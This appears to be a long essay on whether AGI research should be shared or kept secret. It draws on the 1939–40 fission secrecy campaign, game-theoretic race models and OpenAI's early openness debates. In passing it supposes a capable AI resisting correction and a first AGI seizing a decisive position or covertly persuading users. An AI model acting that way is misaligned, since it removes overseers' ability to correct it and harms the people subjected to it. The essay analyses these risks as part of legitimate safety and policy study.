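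Some users proposed compromises between openness and secrecy. One suggested letting trustworthy people study the code at a site they couldn't remove it from, but warned that revealing an AGI's existence would invite spies and attacks. Another thought people should discuss an AI's values publicly and keep quiet about what makes it powerful, which is close to the division Krakovna proposed in 2016.

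### The nuclear precedent

Physicists had faced a similar choice in 1939. In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons. If enough of these split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction, which can power an electricity plant or, in the right material, a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and wanted to keep the crucial results from German scientists. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs Szilard's campaign from private papers and interviews.

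Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that editors delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to help, and so did the editor of the main American physics journal.

The plan for secrecy failed even though only two groups were then doing the key experiment, one at Columbia University in New York and one in Paris. Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. If others published first, he might also have trouble raising money for nuclear power. A mistaken American press report had made it look as if the news was already out. Joliot published, and the Columbia group soon did too.

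A second attempt in 1940 was more successful. Szilard held back one of his papers and persuaded several colleagues to do the same. In June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee of physicists decided which to withhold, and within weeks it was censoring all American research on fission without government involvement.

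| Finding | What physicists did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | Paris published it in March 1939 | Enrico Fermi, at Columbia, saw no secret left to keep |
| How many neutrons each fission releases | Paris and Columbia published estimates that spring | Britain and Germany began official research programmes |
| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons | Columbia withheld it in spring 1940 | German physicists ruled out carbon after their own tests |
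| Reactors can make a new bomb material, later called plutonium | Louis Turner, at Princeton, withheld it in May 1940 | Physicists at Berkeley published the first step in June |

The carbon measurement is the best-known success. A reactor of the kind they were planning needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was a promising candidate. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but gave way after George Pegram, a senior colleague, later asked him too. The Germans turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thought publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

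More recent work attributes less to secrecy. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements. They found that German and American physicists had used the same wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, and that the larger difference was in the graphite itself. After correction, the German graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 for the four American graphites. Unlike German manufacturers, American manufacturers had access to unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material. So Walther Bothe, the German physicist who rejected graphite, was right that the graphite he had was impractical.

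Publishing the American figure would have shown the Germans that carbon was worth purifying, but it wouldn't have given them the coke. It might still have mattered if, as a Siemens manager claimed after the war, the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940.

There is also some doubt about whether Germany had a bomb programme for secrecy to stop. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue that Germany never started one and that its scientists never understood how a bomb would work. The historian Mark Walker thinks the scientists tried as hard as they could with what they had. Both sides agree that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

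Popp and colleagues do allow that secrecy may have mattered somewhat. They think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined project by about mid-1940. Such a project would have needed the findings on carbon and plutonium that American physicists were withholding in spring 1940. That same spring in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out the basic physics of a uranium bomb, apparently in a few days, and kept it secret. The Germans could presumably have worked it out too, but nobody asked them to.

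MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarised a study of Szilard that the institute had commissioned from Katja Grace. The study concluded that his efforts had probably slowed the German project in expectation, but might have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons. MIRI was by then sympathetic to withholding dangerous research, so this modest conclusion is some evidence against more heroic accounts of his efforts.

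In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, said that Szilard's most important contribution was his self-censorship campaign, mainly because of the institutions that grew out of it. The physicists' system for reviewing papers gradually became part of the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. The people who set up the system expected it to be temporary, and even military planners thought that most of the secrecy would end soon after the war, but much of it became permanent. Anyone who proposes withholding AGI research temporarily has to consider who will decide when to end the secrecy.

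Hibbard accepted that keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret had arguably been good for humanity, but he didn't think the lesson applied to AI. Those weapons are useful only for killing. An elite that used them would destroy wealth and lose its legitimacy, so it has reason to hold back. But if an elite used AI selfishly, it could become richer and more powerful, and use the AI to prevent anyone else from developing their own. Secrecy would then protect the people most likely to abuse the technology.

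This is a good reason to distrust whoever keeps the secret, but it doesn't make an outsider with a copy any less dangerous. If the first AGI can block all later ones, it matters a great deal who builds it, so a careful group has more reason to hide its methods from a careless one. The comparison is also weak because a government that learned how to build a reactor still needed uranium, pure graphite and thousands of workers, while someone who obtains the code of an AGI needs only enough computing power to run it. A leak would therefore do more damage than in 1940, with fewer physical obstacles to stop someone from using it.

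### Where the two sides disagree

Some of the dispute depends on the speed of takeoff. Hibbard's plan relies on years of warning, and it fails if the first AGI becomes unstoppable within days. But a hard takeoff would make both a careless copy and a secret project with bad intentions more dangerous, so it doesn't automatically favour secrecy. Which is the greater threat depends on whether the leading group is more careful than those behind it, and outsiders can't easily judge that if the group works in secret.

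The value of secrecy also depends on how many groups can build AGI. A lone group would create competitors by publishing, but secrecy gains little once a dozen others are close behind. Tyler thought that about 80 percent of the technical problem was learning to predict patterns from data, and that software for this would end up in every phone, where nobody could hide it. Szilard had almost ideal conditions for secrecy, with two groups and a common enemy, yet one refusal defeated his first plan. His allies did better once journal editors controlled what was published, but programmers can post code online without an editor's permission.

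The remaining disagreement is about whether sharing helps defenders more than attackers. Hibbard, Tyler, and Goertzel and Pitt all expected well-intentioned people to have more AIs, or better ones, and to use them to contain the rest. That is plausible if each attack does limited damage and defenders can learn from it, but much less so if a single successful attack would be decisive, because defenders would then have to stop every attack.

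## How sharing changes a race: formal models from 2013 onward

Much of the LessWrong argument about sharing AGI code depended on how far competition would push careful groups to take fewer precautions. In October 2013, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published *Racing to the Precipice*, which tried to answer this mathematically. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be very powerful. They found that a team with a small lead can take few precautions without falling behind. To their surprise, they also found that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other.

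The model helps predict the effects of disclosure, though it isn't directly about openness. Publishing code or methods shrinks a leader's lead, while publishing only test results shows rivals how far behind they are.

### A race between two teams

Each team in the model has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works safely with a probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

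A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e, for "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind at all, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Undercutting the leader is therefore worth at most s − D to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value the follower places on that result. So the follower has no reason to undercut as long as

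s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4. The follower would then get 0.2 from undercutting and 0.2 from letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. A lead of 0.05 allows a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster instead of 60 percent. The leader needs a lead of 0.5 to be completely safe. (Nobody knows how to measure a real developer's lead in these units, so the formula is useful for seeing what pushes risk up or down, and not for forecasting it.)

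Sharing code reduces D, which seems to favour secrecy, but it may also reduce e. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to make rivals less hostile. Suppose the leader publishes its code and its lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1. With enmity still at 0.5, the safety it can maintain falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Enmity would also have to halve, to 0.25, to bring safety back to 0.4.

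A leader might also reduce enmity without losing its lead by sharing its profits but not its code. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applied the 2013 model to such an arrangement.

### More teams, and better-informed teams

For larger races, Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, ability matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins. They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own, under three assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

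| Teams | μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is known, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so a crowded race tends to have a narrow lead. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take big risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

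In this model, a race is always safest when the teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win it. Real developers test their own systems, so they can't stay that ignorant. Their practical choice is whether to keep their capabilities private or make them public.

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can be more dangerous with either private or public capabilities, depending on the conditions. The serious risk comes when every team is weak if capabilities are private, and when the top two teams are close, even if both are strong, if capabilities are public. When μ is large, close races between the top two are much more common than races where every team is weak, so public capabilities are more dangerous. But when μ and enmity are both low, public capabilities can be safer, as in the last row of the table.

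### Bostrom's case for sharing some things and not others

Bostrom addressed openness directly in a 2016 technical report, which became a journal article in 2017. Unless he specified otherwise, he used "openness" to mean promptly releasing code and publishing scientific ideas.

He thought the short-term effects of openness were probably good. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so releasing it lets more people use it, though he expected the gain to be small because leading developers already published so much. In the longer term, a rule forcing every company to publish might discourage investment in research, since companies would find it harder to profit from their ideas. The rule would also keep them from duplicating each other's work, and he couldn't say which effect would be larger. He was more confident that a single developer would speed up progress by choosing to be open.

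Bostrom considered two long-term problems. The technical problem is making an advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good.

He worried most that sharing code and science would leave developers with similar abilities near the end of the race, so that the leader couldn't pause for, say, six months to design and test its safety controls. A close race would also rule out controls that make the AI much slower, whereas a team far ahead might be able to use a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

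Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, as Goertzel, Pitt and Tyler hoped. Teams that share code may build AIs with the same flaw, and those AIs could all fail together. Even if the AIs were different, they might balance each other without protecting people.

On the political side, he agreed that openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolise AI. But he thought coordination would be harder among many independent powers, and that this could be disastrous if some future technology made attacking much easier than defending.

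He viewed other kinds of openness more favorably, and called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it didn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful for safety work because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether an AI is safe than about what it can do. They can see when it fails at a task, but a dangerous flaw may not show up until later.

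He also favoured openness about goals. Rivals have less reason to rush if they expect to benefit from one another's success, which corresponds to lower enmity in the 2013 model. He was less sure about disclosing capabilities, which would help governments and the public prepare but might intensify the race.

Bostrom saw that a developer might try to get the advantages of both openness and secrecy by publishing early and closing later, when its work becomes dangerous. While advanced AI is far away, most of what a developer publishes would have spread anyway by the time it matters. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes hasn't made a credible promise to share advanced AI, so it loses one of the main advantages of openness, the assurance that nobody will keep AI's benefits to themselves.

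The verdict also depends on whose welfare counts. Almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so if advanced AI could greatly extend life, a delay would mean that many people alive today die before they can benefit. As a rough illustration, if AI would end all deaths, someone who cared only about saving people now alive might accept about one extra percentage point of extinction risk to get it a year sooner. They might also favor openness because it spreads the benefits. Bostrom argued that a small share of an enormously rich future would be far better for an individual than nothing, and that a larger share might not add much more.

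Someone who gives future generations equal weight would reject that bargain, because a year's delay is a very small loss compared with losing everyone who might ever live. From this point of view, Bostrom thought the tighter race was a strong reason against sharing code and science. He called his conclusions tentative and expected openness to have only a modest effect on how soon AI arrives.

### When knowing about rivals makes a race safer

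In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and adding luck to the model changes its result about information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model for two states by adding a number, m, that measures how decisive a small advantage is. If one state's score is higher by k, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. When k is 0.1, that chance is about 52 percent for m = 1, 65 percent for m = 6, and over 99 percent for m = 50.

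In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, publishing capabilities has two opposite effects. Two states that discover they are close cut back on safety to win. A state that discovers it is far behind may compete less hard, though it might have gambled if it hadn't known. The first effect outweighs the second only when small advantages are very decisive. In the case they plotted, public capabilities became the more dangerous condition at an m of about 6.

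Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy, and suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without giving proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But fear of falling behind can't be the whole explanation, because the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965 and built most of them after learning that it was ahead.

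Another limitation of all these models is that each team chooses its precautions once and can't respond to what the others do. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can respond to each other. Progress brings the firms profit but also creates a risk of a disaster that would ruin both, and each decides when to stop for good. If a firm can see at once that its rival has stopped, neither goes past the point where the added risk of disaster from a little more progress matches the percentage gain in profit.

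If the news travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. Both firms may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster news doesn't always help, because when firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, somewhat faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Much faster news removes this problem.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, and there is danger only when the most capable AI is ahead of it. In the simplest version of the model, the risk is constant whenever that happens. Suppose racing would increase both firms' profits by 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Then both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research if the risk is more than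 5 percent a year, even if they care only about profit.

Even if two firms want the same thing, each still has to believe that the other will hold back. Fudenberg and Koh found that this belief is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is an argument for openness about capabilities, which doesn't require publishing code. A developer could let inspectors confirm that it has paused without telling them how its system works.

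The effect of sharing information therefore depends on whether developers can respond to what they learn. In the 2013 model they can't, so information about a close rival mainly gives them a reason to cut corners. When developers can respond, as in the later models, information also lets them match each other's restraint. AI developers watch each other and release many systems, so the later models seem closer to their situation, at least until one developer is about to build something decisive.

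Developers may also have competitive reasons for what they choose to reveal. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) modelled firms that can hide an early success when nobody knows how hard the project is. In that model, a firm's technology may spread to its rival only if one of them succeeds soon after the race begins. So competition can produce openness early in a race and secrecy later, even without any concern for safety.

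### More developers, and conditional sharing

Open code can also increase the number of developers in the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because dropping out would give up their chance of winning without protecting them from a disaster.

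This seems to support secrecy, if secrecy keeps the number of competitors down. But the same model also supports some openness. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can convince the others that it will go slower and invest more in safety, they should slow down too. A firm will find it hard to convince the others if nobody can inspect it.

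Another model supports Bostrom's concern about common designs. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are similar. Shared code would presumably make such similarity more common. They also found that firms may wait too long in order to learn from rivals' experiments.

A leader can also share selectively, in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Both may keep to this bargain without anyone enforcing it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is within certain limits. The bargain works because the leader can stop sharing. A leader that publishes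 a discovery loses that leverage, because everyone gets the discovery whether or not they give up the dangerous technology.

### One winner, and a fixed price for safety

Most of these results depend on a large prize for finishing first. A commentary in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that others quickly copy what a leader does, so racing ahead often helps competitors advance. If that is right, developers have less reason to gamble on winning, and secrecy protects less of a lead than in the models.

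A race without a single winner isn't necessarily safe. In one version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because some of the benefit goes to its rival. Precautions can fall by half in the extreme case, where enmity is 1, both sides are equally responsible for safety and neither knows its own capability.

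The models also assume that safety work slows developers down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats safety as reducing capability, and it lets countries choose only between pausing completely and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. This is partly true to life, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less careful competitors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. But some safety work also makes a product better. Customers will pay for an AI that reliably follows instructions, and a developer doesn't have to give up its lead to provide one.

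The 2013 model also doesn't allow teams to share methods that reduce how much safety slows them down. To add this, suppose each unit of safety takes away only k units of a team's speed, so its score is c − ks. Repeating the earlier calculation gives a safety level of D/(ke). If a published method halves k from 1 to 0.5, the safety level of a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 rises from 0.4 to 0.8. This is a strong reason to publish safety methods. The leader's rivals can use them too, so whoever wins is likely to be safer.

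The gain disappears if publishing the method also halves the leader's lead. That could happen if the method makes an AI more capable as well as safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists this among the risks of cooperation, along with revealing sensitive information about strategic technology. The benefit of sharing a method therefore depends on how much easier it makes safety compared with how much it helps rivals catch up.

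The most important assumption for secrecy is that a leader will use its lead to work on safety. In the 2013 model it always does, because it gains nothing by finishing early, but real companies can earn money by releasing sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into several parts, one of which is that developers value early rewards more than later ones. Secrecy wouldn't change that preference, though it might weaken the competition.

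In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race made more unsafe choices when they fell behind and fewer when they were ahead. They also became more careful when the risk to themselves was high. This supports the idea that a lead allows people to be more careful, although the participants weren't under pressure from investors or customers to release a product.

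The same experiment suggests a drawback of secrecy, since rivals may feel more pressure to take risks as the leader pulls further ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. A developer that keeps its methods secret to gain time for safety could therefore make its most hostile competitors more reckless, even if it uses the time well. No model can show whether real developers have slowed down after becoming secretive.

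## OpenAI's promise of openness and its early limits, 2015–2018

Bostrom considered what would happen if a developer shared its work early on and stopped sharing once the work became dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, proposed this approach to his co-founders in January 2016, three weeks after they launched OpenAI with a public commitment to sharing.

### What the founders promised

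OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world.

Only the part about patents was a firm commitment, and it concerned patents that OpenAI might never have. Researchers who are encouraged to publish can still withhold work. OpenAI set no deadline and didn't promise to publish everything, and its statement contains nothing about training data or weights. The certificate of incorporation, which the founders filed in Delaware that month, committed OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but didn't specify who would decide when it was applicable.

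*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages released through a later court case and OpenAI's own posts, shows that the founders had considered stronger wording. Three days before the launch, Musk drafted an opening that described the company's philosophy as being to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible". Altman kept the idea of dissemination in his revision. The published version states only a belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", which commits OpenAI to less. The emails don't explain the change.

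The promise grew again in interviews, where Altman went beyond OpenAI's launch statement and promised to give everything away. The journalist Steven Levy wrote that OpenAI "vows to make its results public", in a passage that P2P Foundation's *Open AI* reproduces. Altman's answers in Levy's interview with him and Musk supported that description. Scott Alexander quoted the interview in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay criticising OpenAI's plan. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". He added that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

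### Many AIs as a safeguard

The founders wanted to share AI mainly because they feared that one group, Google, which owned DeepMind, would control it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In June he proposed using the first general AI for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest future (Exhibit 5 in Musk's lawsuit; The Verge, 2026). In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

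Levy asked whether OpenAI would be helping Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the few who aren't, and he expected many AIs to restrain an occasional bad actor in the same way. But if one AI were vastly more powerful than everything else, he argued, nothing could counteract it when it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. Tim Tyler had made much the same argument on LessWrong a few years earlier.

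Altman attached no conditions to the use of OpenAI's published work. Anyone who adapted it could keep the result private, whereas Yudkowsky's licence of 2000 would have required companies to give something back. A large company could therefore combine OpenAI's work with its own secret improvements and end up further ahead, even though the plan was meant to restrain a large company.

The founders also had a different kind of safeguard in mind. In his June email, Altman suggested that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it when it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world. They would keep discussing what to open-source and what to hold back. In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board's approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. But if the board withheld such a technology, only OpenAI would have it, so in the cases that mattered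 most, people would have to rely on the board's judgement instead of having powerful AIs of their own.

### The careful developer and the careless one

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published his essay six days after the launch. It opens with a parable set in the 1920s, in which a group of elites fears that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. Their physicists invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, but a small mistake in building it destroys half the world. The group sends the instructions to every household, and a week later everyone is dead.

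Alexander thought the founders were worrying about the wrong person. They feared a Dr. Evil who would use AI for bad ends, which assumes he could control it. Alexander would have been relieved to learn that anyone at all could control the first superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't worry about safety and wants to finish first.

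Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves time. Dr. Good can win only if the race is unfair, and Alexander had hoped it would be, because the best researchers would understand the danger and join the careful team. Open code removes that advantage. Suppose Dr. Good's team discovers the basic principles of AI and pauses for safety work, but puts what it has learned on the internet. Dr. Amoral can then download it and run it on a supercomputer, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

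Whether this ends in disaster depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, Alexander accepted that there would probably be many AIs of about equal strength, which people could adjust until they cooperated. OpenAI's plan makes most sense in that case. In a hard takeoff, almost no time passes between the first useful AI and one that nobody controls, so giving everyone a copy doesn't help much.

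Alexander expected a hard takeoff partly because of human evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to nuclear weapons. He suggested that human intelligence is limited by constraints such as the size of the birth canal, and that researchers who reached the level of a cow might get the rest of the way by adding hardware. The comparison shows that a small difference in brains can have enormous effects, but it is weaker evidence that AI would advance quickly. Tens of thousands of years is still a long time, and people spent much of it accumulating knowledge rather than growing larger brains.

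He also thought that a powerful AI would be hard to control. A program does what its instructions specify, which may not be what the programmer meant, and a sufficiently capable AI might resist being corrected. Tests on an AI as intelligent as a cow might not show much about how it would behave once it was far more intelligent than people. Careful developers would need a lot of time at the early stage, and a rival with the same code could take that time away.

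Alexander then asked what the founders were afraid of. If someone gained power through AI gradually, he argued, governments would notice and step in, as the American government did when it threatened to break up Microsoft. Overpowering the American military before the government noticed would require a fast takeoff, and in that case publishing the research would also help Dr. Evil. He couldn't find a danger in either case that justified the risk of extinction. Hibbard would have objected that an elite with advanced AI might be able to keep its power permanently, which is much worse than an ordinary monopoly.

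Alexander hoped that OpenAI's leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman had proposed one to Musk a month earlier, but the public didn't know that.

### Two replies in defence of openness

Bill Hibbard, who had argued for open-source AI in 2008, answered in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the first human-level AI would need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build it. Whichever institution built it first would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, so neither its hardware nor its efficiency was likely to increase explosively afterwards. As in 2008, he also expected learning about the world to take time.

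Hibbard used evidence from mammal brains to question whether adding hardware would be enough. The number of steps needed to cross the brain's network stays at about 2.6 even across a ten-thousandfold difference in brain size. Larger brains keep it that low with more connections per neuron, so each added neuron needs more connections than the last. The comparison is suggestive, but engineers don't have to wire a computer like a brain.

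If AI needs that much hardware, a project would be hard to keep secret. Hibbard thought that governments could use AI to help detect and stop secret projects if the public strongly demanded transparency. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a criminal with a stolen design. It is less convincing about Dr. Amoral, who may run a famous company with well-known data centres. Outsiders can see the buildings without knowing what the company is training inside them. Building an AI also takes much more computing power than running a finished copy, so someone who obtains the weights needs less hardware.

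Hibbard's reply also weakens the founders' case. He didn't expect even a slow takeoff to produce many equal AIs, because the earliest ones would earn money that paid for further improvements. A few large AIs would shape the world people lived in. If so, publishing the code wouldn't give most people an AI strong enough to restrain anyone. Hibbard wanted the code published so that the public could watch the AIs' owners. He most feared AI that slipped persuasion into ordinary conversation, and he thought people could resist it if they knew what the AI was for.

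Goertzel replied four days later in *Transparent AGI* (2016), on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben. He conceded that once a particular AGI exists, it might be safer with a chosen group than with everyone. He said this would depend on how good the group was, how many reckless people there were, how much hardware the AGI needed, and whether the rest of the world would fight over being shut out.

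He objected that the choice between open and closed development also affects which AGI gets built. He suspected that a varied community would build a sounder one than a company whose commercial goals narrowed its thinking. Openness might make a malicious group more likely to get hold of an AGI. But a better-designed AGI may be less likely to go wrong in the hands of well-meaning people or of a company with narrow aims. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument, and his case rests on a guess about who would build the safer AGI.

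Goertzel thought secrecy was reasonable if AGI depended on one simple trick and people could trust whoever knew it. He expected something more complicated, built over years from many parts, and thought it would leak from a big company as employees came and went. He also predicted that big companies wouldn't be able to buy everyone, and gave OpenAI's founders as an example of people already too rich to be bought, but that part of his argument didn't hold up for long.

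### Sutskever's email of January 2016

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is blacked out wrote to Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket. The message warned that open-sourcing AI wouldn't solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and linked to an article that gave the arguments. Musk forwarded it to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer.

Sutskever replied 48 minutes later that the article was about a hard takeoff. He argued that if one happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the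 science". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange that March, after Musk had sued. Its main text quotes Sutskever's conclusion but leaves out the article. sdan (2024) posted a copy of the accompanying emails that includes the forwarded message, which links to Alexander's "Should AI Be Open?". The email archive has the same link, so Sutskever almost certainly meant that article.

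Sutskever wrote the email when OpenAI had no product, and in it he described the later closure and gave a safety reason for it. This is evidence against one version of the betrayal story, in which OpenAI's leaders meant to stay open for good and changed their minds once they had something to sell. Sutskever seems to have taken the safety reason seriously. In July 2017 he told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years, running an experiment overnight might give them "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if they had the right algorithm.

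Outsiders have a better complaint, because Altman had said in an interview that even superhuman AI would be open source, and readers couldn't have known what the founders were writing to one another. Brockman was more careful in March 2016, when a fact-checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that this was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

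TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* took the email to mean that openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. Some evidence supports this. Musk had written that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent", and OpenAI was competing for researchers with companies that paid far more. But the founders also expressed concern about concentrated power privately, when they weren't trying to recruit anyone. In April 2016 Musk told an aide that they had created OpenAI to make sure no one company or person controlled AI.

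Sutskever's definition of "open" leaves out the protection described in the interview with Levy, that people would be safe because they had powerful AIs themselves. Under the definition in his email, people receive the benefits of an AI that OpenAI keeps. OpenAI could provide those benefits through a free service and still have sole control of the AI, and Sutskever didn't explain what would restrain it. By August 2017, according to notes by Musk's associate Shivon Zilis, he and Brockman were insisting on an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI.

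He also didn't say how close to AGI was close enough, or who would decide. His argument justifies withholding whatever would help a careless developer build a dangerous AI, but not what is merely useful to competitors. An email from 2016 also can't establish why OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 seven years later.

### The cost of computing

By 2017 the need for more computing hardware had given OpenAI another reason to reconsider. In June Sutskever told Musk that the smallest competitive computer cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he believed that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. The founders had announced $1 billion in commitments, but according to OpenAI the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

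These figures support Hibbard's view that AGI would require enormous resources. They also explain why the founders' wealth didn't keep OpenAI independent, as Goertzel had hoped it would. According to OpenAI, the founders and Musk agreed in late 2017 that they needed a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and the job of chief executive. The others refused, and he left in February 2018.

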